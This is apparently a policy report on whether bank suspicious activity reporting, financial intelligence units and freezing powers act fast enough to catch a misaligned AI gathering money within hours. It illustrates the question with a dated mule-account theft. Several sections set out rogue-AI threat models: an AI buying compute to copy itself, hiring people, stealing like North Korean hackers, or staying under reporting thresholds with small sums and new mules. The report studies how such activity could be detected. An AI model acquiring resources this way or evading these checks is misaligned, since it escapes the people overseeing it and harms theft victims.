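# Fast money and slow financial intelligence: can suspicious activity reporting catch an AI that moves funds within hours?

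## The question and the terms it needs

A payment sent through FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant-payment service for banks, reaches the recipient within seconds. The recipient can spend the money immediately, at any hour of any day, according to the Boston Fed's *FedNow® Service*. If a bank that handled the payment comes to suspect a crime, it must report the payment to the US Treasury. The bank has 30 calendar days to do so after it first detects the suspicious facts, according to *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

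Much financial monitoring works after the event in this way. Banks and other regulated firms watch their customers' transactions and report the ones that look suspicious. A national agency analyses the reports and passes what it learns to police and prosecutors. This arrangement was developed around human criminals, who need time to move money and usually keep committing crimes. Some researchers now suggest using the same records to detect an AI system that is gathering money for aims nobody gave it. Such an AI might finish within hours. Whether intelligence that arrives weeks later would still be useful depends largely on its intended purpose.

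### Reports and the agencies that read them

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank or other regulated firm files with the authorities about activity it suspects is criminal. Many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. Almost all countries require banks to file these reports, according to *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead* (2025), a study comparing the number of reports with the number of money-laundering convictions in the European Union.

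In the United States, a bank's duty to report begins at $5,000, counting related transactions together, and covers both attempted and completed transactions. The bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to disguise its source, or that someone has designed the transaction to get around the reporting laws. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that is out of character for the customer, if it has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. A bank can report on this last ground without a theory of the crime, as long as it knows what the customer normally does and sees a payment that does not fit. In principle, a bank could therefore report an AI's payments even if nobody there had considered that an AI might be involved.

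The reporting rule does not require the bank to hold the money, and a bank that wants to block a payment has to do that separately from filing a SAR. The rule also forbids the bank to reveal that a report exists, except to the authorities and in a few other narrow cases, so the customer gets no warning. This secrecy is useful when a suspect still has money in the account and would run if he knew about the report, but much less useful once the account is empty. The bank must also keep a copy of the report and its supporting documents for five years. These records matter a lot to anyone reconstructing the case later, but they do not speed up the response.

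US reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit (FIU). An FIU is the national body that receives such reports, analyses them and passes the results to investigators. The international definition of an FIU comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The Egmont Group (2025), the association through which FIUs exchange information, adopts the same definition in its charter and makes it binding on members. An FIU should be able to ask reporting firms for more information and have timely access to the financial, administrative and police records it needs.

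The Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units* describes an FIU as an intermediary between private firms and law enforcement that adds analysis. This analysis is useful because a bank knows little beyond its own customers' accounts, so a chain of transfers through five banks looks to each of them like one slightly odd payment. An FIU that holds reports from several of the five can connect the transfers. However, the core definition doesn't include a power to stop payments, so an FIU with only the listed functions would be analyzing transfers that had already happened.

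### Mule accounts, layering and exit

Suppose a thief takes over a company's online banking and sends $40,000 to an account in a student's name. The student has lent out the account for a fee, perhaps without asking how it would be used. This is a mule account, an account that someone else opens or lends and that criminals use to pass money. Within the hour, the $40,000 moves in smaller sums to four more mule accounts at other banks. Two of the holders withdraw cash, and the other two buy cryptocurrency and send it to a wallet the thief controls.

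The splitting and forwarding is layering, which means moving money through several accounts, assets or services to hide where it came from. *AMLNet* (2025), a system that generates artificial transactions for testing detection software, models layering as chains of transfers with delays between them, based on patterns from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. Delays can make the transfers look more ordinary, but they also leave more time for somebody to freeze the money. A launderer who moves everything at once reduces that risk but looks more suspicious.

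Exit is the moment when nobody can freeze the money any longer, because someone has withdrawn it, spent it or made it untraceable. It can come well after settlement finality, the point after which the payment system itself cannot undo a payment. The Cleveland Fed's *An Update on the Federal Reserve’s Instant Payments Service* (2023) said that FedNow payments would have "instant finality". In the example, the first transfer is final within seconds, but for most of an hour the whole $40,000 sits in the student's account, where the student's bank could freeze it.

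Part of a sum can exit before the rest. The cash is out of reach once the two holders walk away from the machine, but the cryptocurrency may still be within reach if it is a stablecoin. A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar, and its issuer can often freeze it.

### Three jobs, three clocks

Financial monitoring can stop a payment, recover the money afterwards, or identify who was behind it. People tend to call all three "detection", which causes much of the disagreement about speed.

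A payment can be stopped only before it settles. A real-time payment (a bank transfer that reaches the recipient within seconds, at any hour) settles too quickly for a person to review, so stopping it depends on software or on a rule that delays certain payments. A suspicious activity report (SAR) filed even one day later cannot stop the payment it describes.

Recovery has a longer clock, which runs until exit. What counts here is the response lag, the time from a suspicious payment to the first action that can stop the money. If the student's bank freezes the account after twenty minutes, the company may get everything back. After two hours there may be nothing left to freeze. Every minute has a price while the money is in motion, and once the last of it has exited a further week of delay costs almost nothing, because the loss is already complete. (Interdiction is the usual word for stopping,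 holding or freezing money before it exits, so it takes in both the blocked payment and the frozen account.)

Investigators find out who was behind a payment mostly by retrospective tracing, which means using records to reconstruct, after the event, where the money came from and where it went. They can do this only while the records survive. Delay makes tracing somewhat harder, because companies delete server logs and mules move house, but an investigator who starts a month late can often still do it. The harder part is identifying who is behind the mule, since the mule's name is the first that the bank's records will show.

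The present system appears to do poorly at preventing money laundering by ordinary criminals. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but they did find evidence that the system helps to enforce the law against criminal enterprises. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025), which proposes AI tools for compliance departments, concludes from their work that the system's main output is intelligence rather than prevention.

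The controls may still deter some laundering, but no one can observe how much there would be without them. If slow reporting rarely prevents anything now, its failure to prevent an AI's transfers would be a smaller change than it sounds, and the main concern would be losing the financial intelligence.

### Why anyone asks this about AI

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This report concerns one that acquires and spends money. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a Bank of England staff blog post that gives Denton's own views, suggests that such an AI might, for example, hire people for tasks it cannot do, buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertising to influence opinion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI released without safeguards could imitate, and perhaps improve on, the methods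 of North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

An AI that needs money may reveal itself through its payments. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of an AI operating outside human control. They propose financial intelligence as one layer of detection, alongside network traffic monitoring, to pick up odd billing patterns, purchases of computing power and flows of cryptocurrency. Other authors would use the financial system to restrict what an AI can do. Denton suggests registering the wallets that AI agents control, flagging unusual payments and keeping ready the power to cut an agent off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions strict identity checks at online financial services to keep a rogue AI from accumulating resources.

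Terrorist financing is the natural precedent because it can also involve modest sums and ordinary-looking payments. Staff of the 9/11 Commission concluded that the controls of the time "were never designed to detect or disrupt" transactions like the hijackers'. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, quotes the Commission's finding that no financial institution filed a SAR on the hijackers and that, even in hindsight, none should have. Investigators still reconstructed much of the plot's finances afterwards, though they never established where the money originally came from.

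The financial signal from an AI could be even fainter. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million output tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill) a day, at a cost of about $75. At that rate, an agent that bought nothing else would take more than two months to spend $5,000, the threshold for the American duty to report. They add that the agent might not pay at all, since it could break into other people's computers and use those. Bank reports therefore look like a poor way to find an AI that is only keeping itself running. They are more likely to reveal one that steals or accumulates money on a larger scale, and speed matters most for large thefts.

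### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that retrospective detection is useless against an AI that acts within hours. By the time a bank has filed its report and an FIU has read it, the AI already has the computing power or services it wanted, and learning how it paid for them changes nothing.

The weak claim is that speed makes retrospective detection useless only for preventing the transfer in question. Nobody will block the payment or get the money back before the AI has used it, but investigators can still work out what happened. That knowledge may help them deal with whatever the AI does next, and it might well prevent another theft.

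Bollinger and colleagues come close to the strong claim when they write that future systems could outpace human analysts entirely, "rendering reactive detection frameworks obsolete before they can even be applied". But they raise this as a possibility for open-source and cyber-threat analysis in general, and do not compare it with the time that payments, reports or freezes take. The same paper recommends financial intelligence as a layer of detection, so they presumably think it can still help.

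*Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, by TRM Labs, is closer to the weak claim. TRM Labs expects AI agents to layer funds across several blockchains in seconds, which leaves less time to intervene, but maintains that the money remains traceable. The company sells blockchain tracing, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

The two claims differ on whether late identification is possible and whether it is useful. It may not be possible because identity checks assume a human at the end of the chain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that buy and sell, asks who the "customer" is when an agent controls a wallet and transacts on its own. Bollinger and colleagues describe the question as changing from "who?" to "what?", meaning that an investigator would have to decide whether a strange pattern of activity came from a misaligned system, a person who had hijacked one,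 or software working normally in unusual conditions.

Whether suspicious activity reporting is too slow to be useful depends on what the AI does after the money exits. The strong claim is most plausible if the AI needed only one purchase and that purchase cannot be reversed. It is less plausible if the AI has to keep renting servers, because a trace that takes two months may still lead to a running machine.

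Both claims also assume that the response lag is longer than the time to exit. This is obviously true when a SAR is filed on the thirtieth day about money that left within the hour. It is much less obvious when a bank telephones another bank the same afternoon, or when a stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet.

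## From a suspicious payment to a filed report

When a thief sends $40,000 to a student's account and the money leaves within the hour, the student's bank can legally take two months or more to report it. The 30-day filing deadline starts only once the bank suspects a crime. Federal law sets no fixed limit on how long the bank may take to become suspicious, and much of the delay can occur during that time.

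### From alert to decision

American bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal bank regulators set common standards. Its chapter *Suspicious Activity Reporting* divides the work into five parts. The bank identifies unusual activity, manages the resulting alerts, decides whether to file, completes and files the report, and then watches for activity that continues. A large bank may have a department for each part, while in a small bank the same employee may read the monitoring reports, research the customer and write the SAR.

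An alert can start when a cashier notices something odd or when a subpoena for a customer's records prompts the bank to look at the account. Other alerts come from monitoring systems, and how soon they appear depends on the system.

In the simpler kind of monitoring, employees read reports that list certain types of transaction, such as large cash deposits or transfers abroad. A report may cover one day, a calendar month or a rolling 30 days. Banks must keep records of funds transfers of $3,000 or more, and FFIEC says that reviewing those records periodically is usually enough at a bank that handles few transfers. At such a bank, a stolen payment could go unreviewed for weeks.

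The windows are long because some patterns take days to appear. One typical filter searches for cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to about $30,000 over 15 days. This works against a customer who keeps coming back, but much less well against a thief who needs the account for only an hour.

Banks that are large or have many high-risk customers typically use automated surveillance, which takes data directly from the bank's core processing system. Some systems apply fixed rules, perhaps a broad one for all retail customers and a stricter one for a riskier group. Others adapt, comparing each customer with their own history or with similar customers. The student's $40,000 would probably stand out under either method. But a rule triggered only by more than $10,000 in cash in a day will miss someone who deposits slightly less, and a system that compares customers only with their own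 history may miss someone whose account has always been strange.

An alert then goes to an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation. The analyst compares the payment with the account's stated purpose and the activity the bank expected, and may need to check the customer's other accounts. If the payment still makes no sense, the bank typically opens a case for a fuller investigation, and someone with the authority to decide determines whether to file a report.

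The analyst can also ask the customer about the payment. In September 2026, US regulators confirmed in a joint statement that a bank may ask about a transaction's purpose or the source of the money, as long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A convincing answer could close an alert the same day, but asking also warns a guilty customer.

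The federal reporting rule sets no deadline for these steps, only for the filing. That deadline runs from a point partway through the bank's review.

### When the clock starts

The 30 days run from what the rule calls "initial detection". If the bank has not identified a suspect by that date, it may take another 30 days to find one, but never more than 60 days in total, according to the eCFR. Money services businesses, which include money transmitters, also have 30 days, but the eCFR gives them no extension for finding a suspect.

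The lack of a suspect can also affect whether the bank has to report. For most criminal violations, the duty begins at $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect and at $25,000 if it can't, according to the FFIEC. For suspected money laundering, the threshold is $5,000 with or without a suspect. If the bank can't identify a person behind an AI, the report could therefore come somewhat later, and the higher threshold could apply for some crimes. In practice, though, the bank could often name the mule as a suspect.

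The 30-day clock for filing a suspicious activity report starts at "initial detection." According to the guidance that BankersOnline reproduces, this is when the bank "reaches the conclusion in which it knows, or has reason to suspect" that the activity is suspicious in the legal sense. Flagging a payment for review does not start the clock, and the guidance accepts that a reasonable review might take an extended period. BankersOnline's *Date of “Initial Detection” and the 30-Day SAR Clock* recounts that FinCEN addressed the timing in October 2000, clarified it in May 2006, and later added examples because banks kept asking.

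This reading is reasonable because many legitimate payments, such as an inheritance or the proceeds of a house sale, are unusual for the account that receives them. If every alert started the clock, a bank with a backlog would be tempted to file on anything it had not yet checked, and FinCEN would receive more reports with less information in each. The drawback is that the official deadline is a poor guide to how soon after a payment the report will arrive.

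The words "reason to suspect" limit the delay somewhat. A bank that already has the incriminating facts presumably can't postpone the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. But the facts may not reach the people who write the reports. ABA Banking Journal (2017), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, answered a question about a bank whose employees had known of a problem but had not taken the appropriate steps to pass it on. Faster monitoring software would not have fixed that failure, which the magazine regarded as the bank's real problem.

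One part of the rule can work within hours. If a violation needs immediate attention, the bank must telephone law enforcement immediately as well as file the SAR. The rule gives an ongoing money-laundering scheme as an example. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of the rule also requires banks to call the agency's regional office.

This call could help if an employee spots the $40,000 while it is still in the student's account. But nobody can make it until someone has recognised the violation, and an analyst who opens the alert two weeks later will find the account empty. The call also goes to the police, who have to contact whichever bank holds the money by then.

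The 30 days are a maximum, so a bank may file on the day it becomes suspicious. It may also report voluntarily when the rule does not require it to, for example because the sum is too small.

### One payment, dated

Suppose the $40,000 reaches the student's account on Monday 2 March 2026. The table shows what the student's bank does from that day on. The durations marked "assumed" are illustrative, and a real bank could be much faster or slower.

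| Date | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 March | The money arrives, and leaves within the hour | From the example |
| Tue 3 March | An overnight monitoring run raises an alert | 1 day (assumed) |
| Mon 16 March | An analyst opens the alert | 13 days (assumed) |
| Wed 18 March | The analyst finds no innocent explanation and opens a case | 2 days (assumed) |
| Mon 30 March | An investigator concludes that there is reason to suspect a crime, which starts the legal clock | 12 days (assumed) |
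| Wed 29 April | Last day to file if the bank has a suspect | 30 days (legal limit) |
| Fri 29 May | Last day to file if it has none | 60 days (legal limit) |

If the bank treats the student as a suspect and uses all the time it has, it files 58 days after the payment. The first 28 days pass before the legal filing period begins, and the length of this stage varies most from bank to bank. If the bank relied on a monthly report and the alert came on 1 April instead, the same review would end on 28 April and the deadline would fall on 28 May, 87 days after the payment.

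A tip from outside can remove most of the early delay. If the company notices the theft on Tuesday morning and its bank contacts the student's bank that afternoon, the student's bank arguably has reason to suspect a crime immediately and must file by 2 April. Even if it filed that afternoon, the account would already have been empty for a day.

Each of the other banks in the chain has its own filing deadline, which runs from when that bank becomes suspicious. The money went on to four more mule accounts, and if the thief split it evenly, each received $10,000, enough to require a report if the bank suspects laundering. Five reports about one theft could therefore arrive weeks apart, and some might never arrive. The rule lets banks share the underlying facts to prepare a joint SAR, but this helps only if one of them already knows that the others are involved.

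Some other countries have shorter deadlines. Under Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act, a firm must report within three business days of forming a suspicion, or within 24 hours if the suspicion concerns terrorist financing. India's rules allow seven working days. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act sets no number of days but requires a report as soon as is practicable.

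The Australian and Indian deadlines also run from the suspicion, not the payment, which limits what a shorter deadline can achieve. With the same assumed review, the Australian deadline would require the student's bank to file by Thursday 2 April, 27 days earlier than the American deadline but still 31 days after the money left. To file within a day of the payment, the bank would have to speed up its own review, which changing the filing deadline would not do.

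### When the activity continues

The student's account may receive more stolen money after the first report. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days. Later guidance let them collect 90 days of activity in one SAR and file it within 120 days of the previous filing.

*Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN and four other federal agencies issued jointly in October, sets out the sequence. The bank detects the activity on day 0 and files by day 30. The 90-day period ends on day 120, and the second report is due on day 150 because the 120-day limit runs from the previous filing. If the bank had no suspect and took 60 days to file the first report, the second is due on day 180.

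In the example, the 90-day period would begin on 30 April, the day after the first filing, and end on 28 July. The second SAR would be due by 27 August. A stolen payment that arrived on 30 April could therefore go unreported for 119 days, even though the bank already suspected the customer. The bank must still telephone about an ongoing scheme during those months, and an alert bank would presumably do so. But the written record that FinCEN can search and analyse might be four months behind.

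Over time, the 90-day suggestion came to look like an obligation to review the customer again after every SAR. FinCEN says no such obligation exists. A bank may rely on its ordinary monitoring if that monitoring is reasonably designed to catch and report suspicious activity. It may also ignore the 90-day cycle and report new activity under the normal deadline.

This could make reports faster or slower. A bank that goes back to the normal deadline has to report the 30 April payment within 30 days of detecting it, which might be almost three months sooner than under the cycle. But if a bank stops reviewing customers again after reporting them, it may not detect the payment at all. The FAQs do not change the law, including the 30-day and 60-day limits.

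They also confirm that a bank need not document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually do if it chooses to document one. This is meant to save work, and analysts with less paperwork may get through their alerts sooner. But it can also make retrospective tracing harder, because an investigator who returns to an old payment may find no record that a bank once looked at it or why the bank let it go.

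### The proposed program rule

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform of the anti-money-laundering programs that banks and other firms must run. A bank would have to assess its own risks and direct more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and activities. The proposal would rewrite the program requirements for banks, adjust those on customer identification and add a section on supervision, but it would not amend the filing rule, so the 30-day and 60-day limits would stay. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, also lists changes to SAR requirements among the reforms that the proposal does not cover.

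The rule was still a proposal at the end of November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The public comment period had closed on 9 June, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators in April, published a matching proposal in July. The advisory firm BDO expects firms to have roughly 12 months to comply once a final rule appears. On that schedule, the new requirements would not bind banks before the end of 2027.

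They could still affect how long a report takes, because the time before the clock starts depends on how a bank runs its program. Moving analysts to high-risk customers should shorten the queue for those customers and may lengthen it for everyone else. A student with a small current account probably counts as low risk until the $40,000 arrives.

Under the proposal, if a bank has set up its program properly, FinCEN would take enforcement action over the program only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. This protection doesn't extend to the filing rule, so a bank that had identified a suspect but filed on day 40 would still be in violation. A bank that let alerts wait an extra two weeks might not be in violation, unless the backlog became serious enough to count as a failure of the whole program.

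The proposal would, however, give banks some incentive to find suspicious payments sooner, though it does not specify how soon. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would have to consider whether the bank had given law enforcement highly useful information or made effective use of advanced monitoring tools, including artificial intelligence.

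## What a financial intelligence unit does with a report, and how soon

Once the student's bank has filed its report, an FIU may take several more months to analyse it. But the British unit answers within about three days when a bank still holds suspicious money and asks whether to release it. A police officer who already has the student's name may also find the report by searching a database, without waiting for an analyst. Financial intelligence therefore arrives months late for some uses of a report, but not for all of them.

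### From receipt to disclosure

Switzerland's FIU, the Money Laundering Reporting Office (MROS), has about 57 full-time staff and received 21,087 reports in 2025, an average of 82 per working day, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Software confirms receipt, and staff then decide which reports to review first.

MROS is testing software that scores incoming reports, and is developing another system to score the people, accounts, companies and transactions in them. It also plans to process some kinds of report largely automatically, including those about money mules, which would probably cover the report on the student. Automation could get that report to a prosecutor sooner, but the scoring relies on criteria that staff define in advance, presumably based on crimes they already know about. If an AI had recruited the student, the report would probably look like any other mule report,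 and the software would have no basis for ranking it higher.

Staff of the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU), part of the National Crime Agency, look through reports every day for any they should fast-track to law enforcement, but they can't read them all closely. The unit received 872,048 reports in the year to March 2024, according to the agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*. Staff read and triaged less than 7% of that number for significant intelligence, and passed less than 7% to law enforcement.

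Reports of suspected terrorist financing have their own route. UKFIU sent 1,101 of them to counter-terrorism police in 2024–25, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. An FIU could set up a similar route for suspected AI activity, but it would help only if banks recognised the activity and marked it in their reports.

An analyst who picks up a report often has to start by working out what crime may be involved. In 29% of Swiss reports in 2025, the bank could not name one. The analyst can ask for more information from the reporting bank and from other banks that handled the money. An FIU with the power to question other banks could follow the $40,000 from the student to the four other mule accounts even if none of their banks had filed a report.

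MROS sent 1,096 of these requests in 2025, and a fifth of the cases it forwarded to prosecutors included information from the replies. Each request adds a delay. EU rules that apply from 10 July 2027 give firms five working days to reply, and an FIU can shorten this to less than 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the text on Springlex (2024), an online edition of EU law.

If its analysis supports the suspicion, the FIU sends that analysis to prosecutors or police. MROS forwarded 1,375 cases in 2025. Excluding four exceptionally large ones, these cases drew on an average of 2.2 reports each, compared with 1.4 in 2022. A prosecutor can do more with a case that combines several banks' reports, but the FIU can't complete such a case until the last report arrives.

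Disclosure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual report 2025* (2026) explains that the services receiving Dutch case files investigate them according to their own priorities. At the end of 2025, MROS knew the status of proceedings in only half of the cases it had forwarded between 2020 and 2023, partly because criminal proceedings take a long time.

### How long analysis takes

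MROS's statistics include the year in which MROS received the reports behind the cases it forwarded in 2025, but not an average time from receipt to disclosure.

| Year of receipt | Reports behind the cases forwarded in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 914, plus 3,500 in the four large cases |
| 2024 | 1,907 |
| 2023 | 79 |
| 2022 | 20 |
| 2021 | 13 |
| Before 2021 | 28 |

Without the four large cases, 69% of these reports had arrived in a year before the one in which MROS forwarded them. This percentage alone does not show how long they waited, because some may have arrived in December and gone to a prosecutor in January. The average number of New Years that passed while a report waited gives a rough measure, since a six-month wait has an even chance of including a New Year and a full-year wait is certain to. The average for these reports was 0.78, which suggests that they were about nine months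 old when MROS forwarded them. This estimate assumes that MROS forwarded cases evenly through the year, and it counts the oldest 28 reports as five years old.

A backlog probably doesn't explain all of those nine months, because a new report will sometimes have led an analyst back to an old one that had looked harmless on its own. The estimate also leaves out every report that MROS has not forwarded, which is most of them.

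At the end of 2019, Switzerland had a backlog of 6,095 suspicious cases awaiting processing, including thousands from earlier years, according to Swissinfo (2020), a Swiss public news service. That was more than nine months' worth of new reports at the time. The annual number of reports has almost quadrupled since 2020, and Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-money laundering office overwhelmed by surge in reports* (2025) describes the office as no longer able to handle the volume.

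Germany's FIU received 374,693 reports in 2025, 41% more than the year before, but sent far fewer analyses to law enforcement (Boffa, 2026, *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*). Its use of urgent measures also reached a record level, according to *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary on the law blog PayTechLaw. The unit may now be concentrating on cases where quick action still helps, or it may be struggling with the volume. The numbers of reports and analyses don't show how long a report waits.

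The British annual report for 2023–24 gives an average time for decisions on transactions that firms are holding, but not for ordinary reports. The claim that analysis comes months later therefore has reasonable support in Switzerland and is plausible elsewhere. These figures cannot establish how long FinCEN would take to analyze the report on the student.

### Searching for a known name

An investigator who already has a name can search the reports directly instead of waiting for analysis. More than 1,600 British law enforcement officials were using a new digital service to do this by May 2026, according to the National Crime Agency (2026). In Switzerland, prosecutors and some other agencies can check whether a person, account, company or cryptocurrency wallet address appears in MROS's database. The search shows only whether there is a match, so an investigator who wants the contents must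 make a formal request.

Suppose the company tells the police about the theft on Tuesday 3 March, and an officer gets the student's name the same day. The officer could search for reports without waiting for the FIU, but would find nothing because the student's bank has not filed yet. If the bank files at the deadline on 29 April, the same search could succeed soon afterwards.

Searching by wallet address could help in an AI case, since there may be no person to name. But the investigator needs the right wallet or account first. An AI that used new mules for every theft might leave several reports in the database with no name in common. Someone would then have to analyse them together to notice that the money had gone to the same place.

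### Powers to hold the money

In some countries, an FIU can hold money while it decides what to do. In Britain, a firm that suspects a transaction involves criminal property can ask UKFIU for a "defence against money laundering", which is permission to go ahead without committing an offence. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the authorities have seven working days to refuse, starting on the first working day after the request. If the firm hears nothing in that time, it may go ahead.

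A refusal starts a moratorium of 31 calendar days, during which the firm still can't proceed and investigators can seek a court order freezing the money. Courts have been able to extend the moratorium since 31 October 2017 in Great Britain and since 28 June 2021 in Northern Ireland. The *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* limits extensions to 31 days each and 186 days in total, so the money could stay where it is for up to 217 days after a refusal.

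UKFIU usually decides well before the seven days are up. Its average decision time fell from 3.1 days in 2023–24 to 2.8 days in 2024–25, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. The unit can also identify suspects the police were not already investigating. In 2023–24 it refused 1,804 requests in cases where it knew of no past or current investigation. In 976 of those cases, the authorities later restrained, froze or forfeited assets, worth £121 million in total.

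Most requests don't end this way. Firms made 57,666 requests in 2024–25, and the authorities obtained 2,048 orders against assets as a result, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners. A single request accounted for more than a quarter of the money.

The procedure also depends on the firm becoming suspicious before it pays. In the student's case, the alert came a day after the money had left, so a request would have come too late. Banks can also skip the request for sums below a threshold, which rose from £1,000 to £3,000 in July 2025. An AI that kept only small amounts in each account might never trigger a request.

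EU Directive 2024/1640, in force since 9 July 2024, requires all member states to give their FIUs similar powers by 10 July 2027. An FIU will be able to suspend a suspicious transaction for up to ten working days while analysing it, even if no firm has filed a report, according to the directive's text on Lawplayer. It will also be able to suspend the use of an account for up to five working days, according to Better Regulation's *Article 24 Suspension or withholding of consent* (2024). Countries may allow longer if their FIU also traces or seizes criminal assets.

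The power to suspend accounts is probably more useful against fast payments than the power to suspend transactions. A transfer can't be suspended once it has settled, but suspending the student's account could still save whatever remained in it and would keep the next stolen payment from moving on. *Article 25 Instructions to monitor transactions or activities* (Springlex, 2024) will also let the FIU order a firm to monitor an account for a set period.

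A companion regulation, 2024/1624, adds a short consent procedure from the same date in 2027. A bank must hold a transaction it suspects until it has filed a report. After assessing the risks, it may go ahead if the FIU does not instruct it otherwise within three working days, according to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Refraining from carrying out transactions*. The regulation has separate rules for transactions that a bank cannot hold, which may include many instant payments.

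Some countries already have powers to suspend transactions. The Dutch FIU can ask a firm to suspend a transaction for five working days and then for another five, according to *New in the Wwft*, a guide to the Dutch law by the consultancy Projective Group. Belgium, France, Italy and Spain also have such powers, but Switzerland's FIU can neither suspend a transaction nor freeze an account.

International standards set fewer exact limits. The Warsaw Convention, a European treaty on money laundering, requires its parties to allow urgent suspensions of transactions but lets national law set their maximum length, as the Council of Europe explains. In 2023, the Financial Action Task Force revised its standards to call for a power to suspend suspicious transactions, which a country may give to its FIU or another authority.

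### When the money crosses a border

If two of the four mule accounts were abroad, an FIU following the money would need help from a foreign unit that has its own queue. MROS received 660 requests from foreign FIUs in 2025 and processed 323 of them that year, along with 99 left over from 2024. The foreign unit may also have to ask a bank for information before it can reply. About a quarter of MROS's requests to Swiss firms in 2025 followed from information a foreign FIU had sent.

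Even a prompt warning is of little use if the country receiving it has no power to act. Projective Group explains that the Dutch authorities often had no basis in criminal law to seize funds immediately when a foreign FIU alerted them. The Dutch suspension power is meant to fill this gap.

The new EU directive also sets deadlines for replies between FIUs, partly because cross-border cooperation was not effective enough under the old rules, according to the preamble on the Council of the EU's site. In urgent cases, an FIU must reply within one working day. If that would be a disproportionate burden, it can take up to three, according to the text on Springlex. It may refuse only in exceptional circumstances.

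These deadlines apply to each request separately. If money passes through three more EU countries and each reply reveals only the next country, the urgent replies could take three working days in total, or nine if every unit uses the longer limit.

An FIU can save time by asking a foreign unit to block the money first and sending the explanation later. MROS describes a Swiss company that received a false invoice for several million francs and sent the payment to a criminal's account in the United Arab Emirates. The company contacted its bank immediately. The police asked MROS to have the Emirati FIU block the transaction, and the money never reached the account. The head of the Emirati FIU can suspend a transaction for up to ten working days and freeze funds for up to 30 days.

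The case is encouraging, but it depended on the victim noticing soon after paying. International transfers can also pass through intermediary banks, which sometimes gives authorities time to act before the money arrives. MROS warns that any delay, particularly when several authorities have to pass on a request, can let criminals move the money abroad or turn it into cash.

### Law, staffing and design

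The law causes some of the delay by setting waiting periods and reply deadlines, and by giving MROS no power to freeze an account. But it doesn't seem to explain why an ordinary report can wait for months. In Switzerland, the main deadline after filing determines when the bank may close the customer's account. The bank may do so if MROS does not tell it within 40 working days that the information is going to a prosecutor. MROS can continue its analysis after that.

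Staffing explains part of the delay. MROS, the Swiss financial intelligence unit, received about 370 reports per full-time employee in 2025, and its head says the team would need to double, according to PwC Switzerland's *The rising tide of suspicious activity reports*. The government expects proposals by the end of 2026 on how to fund the office. But if reports kept growing at the 2025 rate of 39% a year, a doubled team would be back to about 370 reports per person in about two years. MROS concludes that hiring alone can't keep up with the growth.

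British experience also suggests that more staff may not make decisions much faster. Clifford Chance's *NCA annual report highlights* (2025) reports that UKFIU had doubled its number of intelligence officers by 2025. The average time for a consent decision, which had stayed at 3.11 days for two years, then fell by only about a third of a day. The extra staff may have helped more with the analysis of ordinary reports, for which no average time is published.

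The rest of the delay is by design. When a firm asks for consent, it is holding the money and needs an answer by a fixed date. An ordinary report requires no decision, so an FIU can leave it until another report makes it look more important. This may be a sensible use of scarce analysts, because many reports become useful only in combination. If an FIU treated more reports as urgent, its analysts would have less time to connect the others.

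## How quickly payments settle and when they become final

The $40,000 reaches the student by real-time payment within seconds, and the payments that follow can be just as quick. Most of the hour in the example is therefore spent on other steps, such as logging in to accounts, buying cryptocurrency and walking to a cash machine.

### Inside a real-time payment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks to check the recipient's name before a customer can authorise an instant transfer in euros. If the name the customer typed differs from the name on the receiving account, the bank must warn them. This helps a customer who is being tricked, but it does little against a thief who controls a company's online banking, because the thief can enter the account holder's real name or ignore the warning.

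A ten-second time limit starts when the sending bank receives the payment instruction. The bank checks that the account holds enough money and that the payment meets its other conditions, then debits or reserves the amount and immediately sends the payment on. The receiving bank either rejects the payment or puts the money in the recipient's account and confirms this. If the sending bank has no confirmation after ten seconds, it must restore its customer's account to its earlier state.

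The legal maximum for an instant euro payment is ten seconds, but most are much faster. The European Central Bank's *TIPS traffic indicators* (2026) shows that about 87% of euro payments on the bank's own instant-payment system settled within two seconds in April 2026, and about 98% within three. None took more than nine seconds, including the time the receiving bank needed to confirm.

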